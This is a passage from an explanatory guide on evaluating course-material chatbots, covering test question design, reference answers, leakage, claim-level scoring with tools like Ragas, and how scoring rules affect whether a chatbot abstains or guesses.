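The question about the exam room is a harder test than the one about the parking permit, because passages about the exam make the chatbot more likely to guess. For the question with the false premise, the chatbot would be wrong to reply that the materials don't contain the answer, since the syllabus contradicts the student's assumption.

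Partly answerable questions need a separate score for each part. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote five three-part questions and paired each with six versions of the reference material, which covered one, two or all three parts. The incomplete versions often invited a wrong inference. For example, one included the facts that visa applicants must pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same healthcare entitlement, but not what the surcharge covers, so a reader could easily conclude that the whole family's healthcare is free. An instructor can use the same method by deleting the late-work rule from a test copy of the syllabus and asking about it again, provided no other document repeats it.

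In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) include questions that lack essential details. If a student types only "When is it due?", the chatbot should be able to ask which assignment. They also generate questions whose answers are missing from a document collection. Their software takes key phrases from the collection, finds recent news on the same subjects and writes questions from it, then checks that none of the closest passages in the collection answers them.

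An "unanswerable" label may only mean that nobody found the answer. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) cites an analysis of one multilingual test set in which failed searches accounted for 50 to 74% of the questions labelled unanswerable. If the label is wrong, a chatbot loses marks for finding the answer. Before using the label, someone who knows the course should search the materials with several phrasings of the question.

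### Writing the reference answer

A reference answer should be a list of facts rather than a model paragraph, because graders who are given a paragraph may compare wording instead of facts. In *SyllabusQA*, Fernandez, Scarlatos and Lan (2024) give the example of a reply that puts the final exam on December 15 when the date in the reference answer is December 14. The wording is nearly identical, but a student who relied on the reply would miss the exam.

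*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) divides the facts into "vital" ones, which a good answer must contain, and "okay" ones, which it may contain. The method dates from a 2003 evaluation of question-answering systems. According to *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), each fact had to be one that a grader could mark as present or absent. A complete entry for the late-work question might look like this:

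| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | My assignment is two days late. How much do I lose? |
| Must contain | 20% of the mark |
| May contain | 10% per day; at most three days |
| Supporting passage | Syllabus, Late work: "Late work loses 10% of the mark per day, for at most three days." |
| Version | Syllabus dated 1 September 2026 |

If another document states the same rule, the entry should include that passage too, or a grader may reject a valid citation. Recording the version lets staff find the entries to recheck when the syllabus changes. For the open-book question, staff should also list the old slides in the entry and note that the syllabus replaces them.

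Qualifiers such as "most" or "usually" belong among the facts an answer must contain. Mohammadi found that models told to stay within their material still made it sound more definite. For example, the statement that "most programmes require 6.5" on an English test became an unqualified requirement of 6.5. A grader won't catch this if the reference answer also omits "most".

Reference answers also contain mistakes. Fernandez and colleagues had more than 200 people write 5,078 question-answer pairs about 63 real syllabuses. When a syllabus stated the answer explicitly, the writers copied the supporting text. An experienced instructor checked a sample and found that 77% of the answers included all the relevant information and 82% were fully relevant and supported. Ambiguous syllabuses caused some of the faults. A second member of staff who answers the questions without seeing the first person's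 answers can find many of these problems before the chatbot is wrongly marked down for them.

### Leakage from forum threads

Some chatbots search old forum threads along with the course documents. The assistant in *Oversight in Action* (2024), used in a programming course at the University of Auckland, had access to the previous year's discussions. If an evaluator also takes test questions from those threads, the chatbot can find the instructor's reply to each question and copy it. The score is then weak evidence of how the chatbot would handle a new question.

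*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search the web, separates pages that contain only the test question from pages that also contain its answer. Pages with the answer make the test invalid, but pages with only the question can also help the chatbot, for example if an unanswered thread quotes the relevant slide. A syllabus passage that answers the question is not leakage, because the chatbot is supposed to find it.

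The simplest way to prevent this is to choose test questions that students asked after the date of the newest thread in the index. The chatbot can then be tested as students will use it, with the old threads still in the index. If there are too few recent questions, the evaluator can use older ones and remove their threads from the index. Near-copies must also be removed, because students ask the same things every year. Searching the index for each test question and reading the top results will find most near-copies. The file of test questions and reference answers should never be uploaded to the chatbot.

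Searches readily return text that resembles the question. When Shen and colleagues included past exams and quizzes in their index, similar questions took up an average of 7.5 of the top ten results for conceptual posts. They removed the exams and quizzes from the search to make room for lecture material, which would also reduce leakage.

### Two test sets written by a model

In *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, Jain, Cui and Chen (2025) built a set of 3,176 questions about history, literature, science and computer science texts. The language model GPT-4.1 screened out front matter and other irrelevant text, summarised the rest, and wrote questions and answers from passages, sections and whole books. Of the questions, 2,734 need only a paragraph or so of the source text, 309 need a section and 133 concern a broad theme. A typical narrow question is "Which genera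 of soil bacteria are involved in the denitrification process?", which reads more like an exam question than a request for help.

GPT-4.1 then filtered out trivial and unanswerable questions. This suited the study's purpose of comparing how well systems find and combine information, but the resulting set does not penalize a chatbot that never abstains. The published steps also don't include a check for borrowed wording. The texts include *Moby-Dick* and *Little Women*, which a model may know without searching. For a second test, the researchers used an existing set of 3,005 questions about textbooks with deliberately altered facts, such as night-vision goggles that detect ultraviolet light, so a model that relies on its own knowledge answers incorrectly.

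The Syllabot researchers generated 100 questions, but these tested more of what a course chatbot needs to do. GPT-5.5 wrote 75 answerable questions from chosen syllabus passages. Some kept the passage's words, some paraphrased them and some required three passages. The other 25 had no answer in the syllabuses. The researchers also gave Syllabot's language model the 75 answerable questions without any documents, and it declined to answer 70 of them. This suggests that most of the questions required the syllabuses, at least for that small model.

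With 25 unanswerable questions, each reply changes the abstention score by 4 points. All 25 are in one category, so a good score could come from easy questions, like the one about the parking permit, and hide failures on harder ones, like the one about the exam room. GPT-5.5 wrote all 100 questions in the set, so they don't show how often students ask any of them.

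## Scoring factual correctness against the documents

Once the test questions have reference answers, a grader can score the chatbot's replies for factual correctness. The grader can check whether the retrieved passages support a reply, whether it agrees with the reference answer, or whether it is true. Some replies pass one of these checks and fail another, as in the databases course:

| Reply | Do the passages support it? | Does it agree with the reference answer? | Is it true? |
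|---|---|---|---|
| "The exam is open-book", from the old slides | Yes | No | No |
| "A table can have several foreign keys", when the passages only define a foreign key | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Every table must have a primary key", as the lecture slides teach | Yes | Yes | No |

The open-book reply is a common example of an answer that is grounded in the documents but wrong, and the grader needs the reference answer to catch the error. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) separates faithfulness from correctness for this reason.

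The foreign-key reply is correct but ungrounded. In *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026) tested a tutoring chatbot at Abertay University in Dundee with questions generated from each course's learning objectives, whether or not the uploaded materials covered them. They describe how the chatbot could give the same kind of reply when the materials lacked a topic, answering correctly from the model's own knowledge but scoring low for grounding.

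The primary-key reply repeats a simplification for beginners. Most database systems let you create a table without a primary key, but the instructor expects the textbook answer in the exam, so it would be harsh to mark the chatbot down.

The reference answer is therefore the best main standard for a course chatbot. Grounding is worth scoring separately because it helps show where an answer came from. Truth matters most when staff write the reference answers, because if a reference answer is wrong, the chatbot loses marks for a correct one.

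### Counting claims

A reply of several sentences can be partly right. Graders can deal with this by splitting it into claims, each a single statement that they can check on its own, and then counting:

precision = claims in the reply that the passages support / all claims in the reply

recall = reference facts that the reply contains / all facts in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

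Suppose a student in the databases course asks how the group project works. The reference answer has five facts: students work in groups of three, the project counts for 30% of the course mark, it is due in week 10, each group gives a presentation, and one member submits for everyone. The chatbot replies, "You work in groups of three. The project counts for 30% of the mark and is due in week 10. You can choose your own group."

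The answer makes four claims. The passages support the first three but don't mention choosing a group, so precision is 3/4 = 0.75. The three supported claims match three of the five reference facts, so recall is 3/5 = 0.60. F1 combines precision and recall: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67.

A chatbot can't get a high F1 just by being cautious. If it had given only the due date, precision would be 1 but recall would be 0.20, for an F1 of 0.33. Precision and recall are still more useful separately than combined in F1, because low precision means the chatbot is adding things and low recall means it is leaving things out.

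Es, James and colleagues (2023) automated the precision count in *Ragas*. Their software, also called Ragas, prompts a language model to split the answer into statements, then prompts it again to check each statement against the passages. They call the result faithfulness.

The score depends on how finely the grader splits the reply. *Faithfulness*, a page in the Ragas software documentation, gives the example answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879", but the passage gives 14 March. When split into a place and a date, the answer scores 1/2. If the year counted as a separate claim, the same answer would score 2/3.

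Precision also weights every claim equally. If the chatbot had given the wrong due date but got the other three claims right, precision would again be 0.75, but the group would hand in its project late. A reply that contradicts a current course rule therefore still fails, however many of its other claims are correct.

Some evaluators check precision against the reference answer instead of the passages, which can penalize useful detail. Suppose the reference answer to the late-work question is just "20% of the mark" and the chatbot replies, "You lose 20%, because the penalty is 10% per day." The syllabus supports both claims, so precision is 1 against the passages but 0.5 against the reference answer. Evaluators can fix this by listing the daily rate among the facts that an answer may contain.

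### Why matching words fails

Older automatic measures compare the wording of a reply with that of the reference answer. ROUGE-L, for example, is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference answer is "You lose 20% of the mark", the wrong reply "You lose 10% of the mark" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83, while the correct reply "One fifth" shares none and scores 0.

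SyllabusQA is a 2024 set of questions about real syllabuses. Fernandez and colleagues asked people to write two questions of each of seven types for a syllabus. Some questions need a yes or no, one or more facts, or a summary. Others take reasoning ("Can I start the class six weeks in and get an A?") or have no answer in the syllabus.

Fernandez and colleagues scored the answers with a measure they call Fact-QA. GPT-4 split each answer into facts and calculated the share that the reference answer supported, which gave precision. For recall, it split the reference answer into facts and calculated the share that the chatbot's answer supported. The researchers checked GPT-4's work on 5% of the test questions and judged 78% of it correct, 15% partly flawed and 7% poor. The faults included arithmetic errors and splitting facts too finely.

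| Who or what answered | Wording (ROUGE-L) | Fact precision | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.419 | 0.707 | 0.664 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on SyllabusQA, with search | 0.429 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| GPT-4 with search | 0.260 | 0.456 | 0.728 |
| Llama 2 70B with search | 0.146 | 0.261 | 0.661 |
| Llama 2 70B without search | 0.090 | 0.129 | 0.322 |

The trained Llama model matched people's wording slightly better than people matched each other's, but fewer of its facts were right. In one answer, it gave the grading breakdown as 30% exams, 20% attendance, 25% case analysis and 25% group project. In the reference answer, exams counted for 40%, attendance for 10% and the group project for 20%, and there was no case analysis. The wrong answer still scored well on wording because it looked much like the reference answer.

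GPT-4's wording, by contrast, was much further from the reference answers, yet it recovered more of the facts than people did. It scored low on precision partly because Fernandez and colleagues had cut the reference answers to yes/no questions down to a single word, which left nothing to support any explanation GPT-4 added.

A chatbot could score higher than the humans did, because the human scores compare answers by paid online workers who didn't know the courses with those of one experienced instructor. The models date from 2023, and nobody seems to have published SyllabusQA scores for newer ones, so the table is more useful for understanding the measures than for judging what a chatbot can do today.

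Cakar (2026), in *GPT-only vs. GPT with RAG*, found a similar conflict between word matching and human judgment. Cakar asked GPT-3.5 Turbo questions about a German university's programmes, with and without access to the university's documents. On easy questions about one programme flyer, the model without documents scored higher for word overlap, 0.72 to 0.68. Three programme directors, who didn't know which system had written which answer, rated the answers based on the documents higher, 0.71 to 0.45. However, there were only ten easy questions, and the directors' ratings were nearly tied on harder ones.

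### The four Ragas measures

Ragas is now a common way to score RAG systems, and studies of course chatbots often report four of its measures. A language model makes the judgments behind each one. (In the original tests, its choices matched people's more often for faithfulness than for relevance.)

| Measure | How Ragas calculates it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Share of the reply's claims that the passages support | Outdated passages; facts the reply leaves out |
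| Answer relevancy | Similarity between the student's question and questions that a model writes from the reply | Whether the reply is true |
| Context precision | How near the top of the search results the relevant passages are | Relevant passages that the search didn't return |
| Context recall | Share of the reference answer's claims that the passages support | Whether the chatbot used the passages; errors in the reference answer |

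Answer relevancy is the least intuitive of the four. By default, a model reads the reply and writes three questions that the reply might answer. The software converts these and the student's question into lists of numbers, then averages the cosine similarity between each generated question and the student's. Chatbots use the same measure to search passages. Ragas' *Response Relevancy* acknowledges that this does not evaluate factual accuracy. For example, the replies "You lose 20% of the mark" and "You lose 50% of the mark" would lead to much the same questions and score.

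Answer relevancy also gives "I don't know" a zero. According to NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which documents a copy of the measure, this happens if the model labels the reply non-committal each time it writes a question from that reply. In *All for law and law for all* (2025), a study of legal question answering, two prompts both scored about 0.9 once the researchers removed this rule. They concluded that the measure had mainly reflected how often the system declined to answer.

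To calculate context precision, the software finds, for each relevant passage, the share of passages down to that rank that are relevant, then averages these shares. If the relevant passages come first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. Ragas' *Context Precision* gives an example in which an irrelevant passage doesn't lower the score when ranked below the only relevant one, but halves it when ranked above. A search that returns the late-work rule followed by five useless passages would score 1. So would a search that returns only one of the two passages the chatbot needs, provided it ranks that passage first.

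Context recall covers this gap because it starts from the reference answer. But the judging model can fill in missing facts from its training. In the example on Ragas' *Context Recall* page, the reference answer is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the only passage reads "Paris is the capital of France." The passage doesn't mention the tower, so the score should be 0, but the printed output is 1.0. An instructor who uses this measure should check some of its judgments by hand, especially on general topics that the model's training covered well.

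### Finding the cause of an error

A wrong reply alone doesn't reveal whether the search or the language model caused the error. Scoring retrieval separately narrows it down, as *ragR* also recommends. For a wrong reply, the grader checks whether the retrieved passages contained the right answer and whether they support what the chatbot wrote:

| Did the passages contain the right answer? | Do they support the reply? | Likely cause | Where to start |
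|---|---|---|---|
| No, but another passage in the materials does | No | The search missed it and the model guessed | Change the search or the way the software cuts passages |
| No, and no document does | No | The materials have a gap and the model guessed | Upload the missing information and tighten the prompt |
| Yes | No | The model misread the passage or added to it | Change the prompt or the model |
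| Yes or no | Yes | A document is wrong or outdated | Correct or remove the document |

The open-book reply belongs in the last row. A better model or search might reduce such errors, but deleting the old slides is simpler.

Retrieval can be checked without a language model if each test question comes with a list of its supporting passages. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* scored Syllabot's searches this way, by comparing the retrieved passages with the ones its evaluators had chosen for each question. Ragas has a version of this check that matches passage IDs. If a question has four supporting passages and the search returns one of them, recall is 0.25. The list has to be complete, because a search that returns good passages missing from it can score 0.

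To check what caused a wrong answer, an evaluator can give the model the right passage by hand and ask the question again. If the answer is now correct, the search probably caused the error.

The diagnosis also depends on having an independent reference answer. Rumble and colleagues had none for the 660 questions in their LEA evaluation, so they used the chatbot's own reply as the reference for context precision and context recall. They acknowledge that the results measure only whether the reply is consistent with the retrieved text. A chatbot that answered "open-book" from the old slides would get full marks on both metrics.

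| Course | Faithfulness | Context recall |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (master's) | 0.685 | 0.609 |
| Data structures (undergraduate) | 0.609 | 0.404 |
| Psychology (master's) | 0.499 | 0.556 |

Rumble and colleagues suggest that recall was low in data structures because the software had split blocks of code into separate passages, though they treat this as unconfirmed. Because each reply served as its own reference, context recall became the share of the reply's sentences that the passages support, which is almost the definition of faithfulness. The low score could therefore also mean that the model wrote code from its own knowledge. It is also a little worrying that different courses scored lowest on two such similar measures.

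### How closely chatbots follow a textbook

In *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026) measured how much of a chatbot's explanation comes from the textbook it is supposed to use. They chose open-access textbooks on Java, Python and Pharo, a less common programming language. For each book, they took 30 of the most viewed questions on the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, leaving out topics the book didn't cover. Six language models answered the 90 questions, first without the books and then with up to ten retrieved passages. In the second round, they prompted the models to combine the most relevant passages and give a page reference for every statement.

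Their measure of adherence resembles claim precision, with a cruder test of support. Software breaks the explanation into clauses of subject, verb and object, converts each clause into a list of numbers, and looks for similar clauses in the textbook. Then:

adherence = clauses with a similarity above 0.7 to a textbook clause / all clauses in the explanation

Without the books, median adherence was 0%, even though the models answered the questions correctly. With retrieval, the median ranged from 22.2% for GPT-4o to 40% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most systems produced explanations of 212 to 295 words in which only two or three clauses matched the book.

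Some of the unmatched material clearly came from outside the documents. When asked how to read a file with a particular encoding in Pharo, the GPT-4o system recommended a component called UTF8TextConverter, which the Pharo book never mentions. The models were prompted to give examples where needed, and they often used outside knowledge when they did.

The percentages also depend heavily on the cut-off. Sovrano and Bacchelli report that with a cut-off well below two thirds, a clause counts as adherent if it shares only a subject, verb or object with the book, while at 0.9 or above almost nothing counts. Similarity also doesn't establish support. "The exam is open-book" and "The exam is closed-book" are very similar clauses, whereas a valid conclusion drawn from two separate pages may resemble neither page. The study is good evidence that these models added a lot to what the textbook says,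 but a score of 22% doesn't mean that the other 78% was unsupported, let alone wrong.

Sovrano and Bacchelli argue that explanations go beyond the book because they answer questions the student didn't ask. To explain dependency injection, a way of supplying a program's parts from outside, a chatbot also has to explain what a dependency is. An ordinary search retrieves passages only for the original question, so the model fills in the rest from memory. They therefore had the system choose up to five background questions, drawn mostly from the textbook, and retrieve passages for each. Median adherence rose from 33.3% to 54.5% for the smaller of two Llama 3 models. It also rose from 22.2% to 33.3% for GPT-4o, whose overall improvement was not statistically significant.

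In the same study, 165 people with programming knowledge rated explanations by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The extra retrieval didn't significantly reduce satisfaction, relevance or perceived correctness. But explanations written with the textbooks weren't rated significantly higher than those written without them, even though the raters had an accepted answer for comparison. So for popular programming questions, following the book more closely made little difference to whether people thought an answer was correct.

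### Is outside knowledge an error?

Evaluators disagree about how to score claims that go beyond the documents. A strict standard counts all such claims as errors. In *RAG Faithfulness*, the vendor LatticeFlow AI describes its own test, which lowers the score for any claim the retrieved text doesn't support, whether the model learned it in training or made it up. ChatEd's rubric also had a criterion against information from outside the documents.

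The strict standard suits course rules, which general knowledge can't supply. Courses also have their own definitions and notation, and students can't trace an outside claim back to a slide. The standard also makes grading easier, because graders compare the reply with the passages and don't have to investigate whether every extra statement is true.

*PustakAI* (2025) offers some support from school subjects. A model that did very well on general questions about Wikipedia did far worse on English and science questions from a school curriculum when it didn't have the textbook. The researchers conclude that general knowledge can't replace the curriculum. But part of the drop may come from wording, because the score they emphasize appears to reward matching the reference answer's words.

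A more tolerant standard accepts outside knowledge if it is correct and the chatbot labels it as coming from outside the course. The case for this standard is strongest when retrieval fails. Sovrano and Bacchelli asked about the difference between "self" and "yourself" in Smalltalk, the language family that includes Pharo. The search missed the textbook's brief mention of "yourself", and the smaller models wrongly answered that it didn't exist. The larger models usually avoided this mistake by using knowledge from their training, for which a strict grader would mark them down.

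Suppose two chatbots in the databases course each answer "What is a foreign key?" with four claims, two of which come from the slides. The first chatbot adds, with a label, that a table can have several foreign keys and that a foreign key can refer to its own table. Both additions are true. The second invents two course rules: that foreign keys won't be on the exam and that students may skip the lab on them.

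| Way of scoring | True, labelled additions | Invented course rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: count only claims the passages support | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Tolerant: also count outside claims that are correct and labelled | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

Unlike the strict score, the tolerant score distinguishes a helpful reply from a harmful one, but only because somebody checked the additions.

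Some graders skip that check. The grading prompt in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a study of how models learn new facts, accepts extra information as long as the answer conveys the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it. That may be enough for short factual questions. But if the reference answer here only defines a foreign key, the reply passes despite the invented exam rule, because the rule doesn't contradict the definition.

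An instructor can apply different standards to different topics. For deadlines, marks and exams, any claim from outside the materials should count as an error. For concepts, an addition that is correct and labelled as coming from outside the materials does little harm and may be what the student needed. The label matters because it shows the student which part the instructor hasn't vouched for, but a false claim should still count as an error, even when labelled.

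For conceptual questions, it helps to report both the strict and tolerant scores. The first foreign-key reply gets 0.50 for grounding and 1.00 when correct additions are also counted. If many replies show that gap on the same topic, the instructor can add the missing facts to the slides.

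## Scoring whether the chatbot admits what it does not know

Correctness scores cover only the questions that a chatbot answers. To judge whether it should have answered, evaluators sort every reply by whether the course materials contain the answer and whether the chatbot gave one.

| | Chatbot answers | Chatbot abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | Right or wrong answer | Needless abstention |
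| **Unanswerable question** | Unsupported answer | Proper abstention |

Two rates summarise the table:

abstention rate on unanswerable questions = proper abstentions / all unanswerable questions

needless abstention rate = needless abstentions / all answerable questions

An evaluation has to report both how often the chatbot declines questions the materials can't answer and how often it declines questions they can. A chatbot can score a perfect 100% on the first measure by declining every question, or a perfect 0% on the second by never declining.

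The abstention rate also depends on how close the unanswerable questions are to the topics in the documents. *Evaluating RAG chat apps* (Fox, 2024) separates questions unrelated to the documents from questions on similar topics, which a model is more likely to answer from its training. *RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write unanswerable questions, either about things a document doesn't mention or from a different document. Questions from an unrelated document are likely to be easy for the chatbot to decline, like the one about the parking permit.

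### Partial answers, hedges and referrals

Many replies fall somewhere between an answer and an abstention. Fox has a language model rate each reply from one to five stars. A complete answer with no sign of doubt gets one star, and a plain "I don't know" gets five. Hedged replies that still attempt an answer get two or three. A reply needs at least four stars to pass.

The table below applies a similar idea to the databases course, using the 0–2 limits scale from the rubric.

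| Question | Reply | Count it as | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which room is the exam in? | "The course materials do not give the exam room. Please ask your instructor." | Proper abstention | 2 |
| Which room is the exam in? | "I'm not certain. Try rephrasing your question." | Proper abstention, but a vague one | 1 |
| Which room is the exam in? | "The materials do not give the room, but it will probably be the usual lecture hall." | Unsupported answer | 1 |
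| Which room is the exam in? | "Probably the usual lecture hall." | Unsupported answer | 0 |
| My assignment is two days late. How much do I lose? | "I think you lose 20%, but check the syllabus." | Right answer | 2 |
| My assignment is two days late. How much do I lose? | "The materials do not give a late penalty. Please ask your instructor." | Needless abstention | 0 |

Fox would give four stars to the reply that suggests rephrasing, since it makes no attempt to answer. But rephrasing can't help when the room isn't in the materials, and the student may try several phrasings before giving up. The rubric's middle level should therefore also cover replies that decline without saying what information is missing.

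An answer hedged with "probably" still counts as a guess, not an abstention, because the student leaves with a room in mind. A needless abstention still counts against the chatbot, even when it comes with a polite referral.

In a good referral, the chatbot says what its materials lack and where else the student can look. *Jill Watson* (Taneja, Maiti and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from a real class at Georgia Tech. A student asked for the grading rubric for the first homework. The chatbot replied that its materials didn't include it and suggested checking Canvas (the university's course website) or asking the instructor. Graders should check the contact details in such replies, because a made-up email address is also an unsupported claim.

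If a student asks "Is the exam closed-book, and which room is it in?" and the chatbot says only "It is closed-book", it gets 2 for the first part and 1 for the room. It gets 1 for the room because it didn't invent an answer but also didn't tell the student that it had left the room out.

### Two chatbots, three scores

Suppose an instructor tests two chatbots on 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions.

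| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 63 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 3 |
| Needless abstentions | 2 | 14 |
| Proper abstentions | 8 | 18 |
| Unsupported answers | 12 | 2 |
| **Abstention rate on unanswerable questions** | **40%** | **90%** |
| **Needless abstention rate** | **2.5%** | **17.5%** |

Which one is better depends on the scoring:

| Scoring | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
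|---|---|---|
| 1 point per right answer | 70 | 63 |
| 1 point per right answer or proper abstention | 70 + 8 = 78 | 63 + 18 = 81 |
| The same, minus 1 point per wrong or unsupported answer | 78 − 20 = 58 | 81 − 5 = 76 |

Chatbot A answers 90 of the 100 questions, and 20 of those answers (22%) are wrong or unsupported. Chatbot B answers 68, of which 5 (7%) are wrong or unsupported. However, B declines to answer 14 questions on topics covered by the materials.

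The scores also depend on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If only 5 in every 100 were unanswerable and the chatbots kept the same rates on each kind, A would lead 85 to 79 with a point for each right answer or proper abstention. With the penalty, B would still lead, but only by 75 to 73. An instructor should therefore estimate the real share of unanswerable questions, which the Warsaw survey showed can be large, before relying on a single total.

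### When guessing pays

A penalty for wrong answers implies a level of confidence below which a chatbot should abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the chance of being right is p, an answer earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Answering pays when this is above 0, the score for abstaining. That means p must be greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

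p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* uses a penalty of 4, which raises it to 80%. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so even a wild guess raises the expected score.

A chatbot needs a higher chance of being right to justify answering if proper abstentions earn a point, as they do in B's 76 to 58 win. If there is a 30% chance that the materials lack the answer, abstaining earns 0.3 points on average. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, answering then scores better on average only if the chance of being right exceeds 65%.

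Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this arithmetic helps explain why language models make things up. Developers train and choose models by their scores on standard tests. Of ten popular tests that they examined, nine marked answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses gets a higher score than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. Searching documents doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn a point when the search fails. (Their preprint gives 2 as the penalty for a 75% bar, but by its own formula the penalty is 3.)

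*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got over three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust how often it guesses. They tried this with four models from 2025 on 4,326 questions, and the models did abstain more as the stated confidence threshold rose. But under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher. An instructor who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" in a chatbot's prompt should expect some effect, but not that nine in ten of the answers will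 be right.

The replies mostly concern how much the incentive to guess explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that grading encourages guessing but argues that this amplifies an error rate that has other causes, including flawed training data. Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to the initial training on text, before any such test is used. Abbott, in *Why language models hallucinate*, objects that OpenAI's account of the research confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. That objection concerns where falsehoods come from and doesn't affect the scoring arithmetic. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that the idea isn't new and says the new part is the claim that changing training and evaluation could fix the problem. Some national exams, including earlier versions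 of the American SAT, have long deducted marks for wrong answers.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes an alternative to a fixed penalty: training a model to state its confidence along with each answer. The training reward includes a Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer loses 0.81 if the model stated 90% confidence and 0.25 if it stated 50%. This training improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and results, but few instructors can retrain the model behind their chatbot.

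But instructors do choose between chatbots and between prompts, and the same incentive applies to those choices. An instructor who counts only right answers will choose chatbot A, and if she then adjusts its prompt to raise that score, she will probably make it guess more.

A single penalty also treats all errors alike, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A course could set the penalty at 4 for errors about deadlines and exam rules and at 1 for errors about concepts, which are usually easier to correct.

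### Telling the model to abstain

The simplest way to make a chatbot abstain is to instruct it to. Borrás-Gené (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a RAG-Based Educational Assistant Grounded in Course Materials*, tested an assistant with such an instruction, built for a vocational course in network administration in Spain. According to the preprint, the software passes the five closest passages to GPT-4o mini for every question, however poor the match. The prompt instructs the model to use only those passages and to return a fixed message if they don't contain enough information.

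The test used 30 prompts. Sixteen were fully answerable, and the assistant answered all of them, giving 13 fully correct and 3 partly correct answers, so its needless abstention rate was 0%. Another eight asked about things outside the materials, and it declined seven, an abstention rate of 87.5%. The numbers are small (one more failure would have lowered that rate to 75%), and Borrás-Gené, who built the assistant, also rated the answers.

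The failed prompt asked about a Route in OpenShift, a commercial platform built on Kubernetes, which is software for running applications across many computers. The search returned closely related passages on Kubernetes that didn't support an answer, but the model answered from them anyway. The exam room question poses the same problem.

The study also shows that proper abstention leaves some students without answers. More than half of the 19 students reported questions that the assistant couldn't answer because the materials lacked the information, according to *Cuando la IA solo puede estudiar tus apuntes*, a blog post about the classroom trial (Borrás-Gené, 2026). Borrás-Gené describes this as a trade-off between control and coverage, and suggests adding vetted supplementary sources, with labels that show students where each answer comes from. An instructor could use a log of proper abstentions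 to decide which documents to add first.

Rewording the prompt may not help a chatbot much in admitting what it doesn't know. Fox's chatbot, which answers from his own blog, handled about 68% of unanswerable questions correctly. Stricter prompts that allowed an answer only if the sources contained all of it didn't improve the score. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised it to 75%. Both models are now old, and a current one might do considerably better, but the result is a reason to test a new prompt before trusting it.

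Retrieved passages can make a model less likely to abstain. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models with and without retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without the text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of that drop is desirable, since the text often contained the answer. But when it didn't, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may increase a model's confidence. If so, testing a chatbot's model without documents, as the Syllabot researchers did, will make it look better at abstaining than it is in use.

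### Similarity thresholds

A chatbot can also decline to answer automatically when no passage is similar enough to the question. The decision then doesn't depend on the language model, but similarity measures whether a passage is on the same topic, which is a poor guide to whether it contains the answer.

Suppose "Which room is the exam in?" scores 0.71 against a passage about the exam that doesn't give the room, while "handed in 2 days late what happens" scores 0.62 against the late-work rule. (Both numbers are made up.) With a threshold of 0.65, the chatbot would try to answer the question about the room and refuse the one about late work. With 0.60 it would try to answer both, and with 0.75 it would refuse both. No threshold gets both right, because the question it should refuse scores higher than the one it should answer.

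Both failures occur in practice. JAMN Bot's threshold never took effect, while CourseChat's made it refuse questions that its materials covered. A threshold probably wouldn't have prevented the OpenShift error, because the passages were so closely related to the question.

A similarity threshold works better for questions that have nothing to do with the course. Evaluators can choose one by plotting the top similarity scores for answerable and unanswerable test questions. If the two groups of scores overlap heavily, evaluators need another method.

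### Checking the answer against the passages

Software can instead let the model write an answer, then check whether the passages imply it. Jill Watson, the Georgia Tech chatbot, prompts the language model to make this check. If the reply fails, the student still sees it, with a warning above it that confidence is low and a suggestion to verify it. For scoring, the reply still counts as an answer, and a made-up detail such as an exam room is still unsupported despite the warning.

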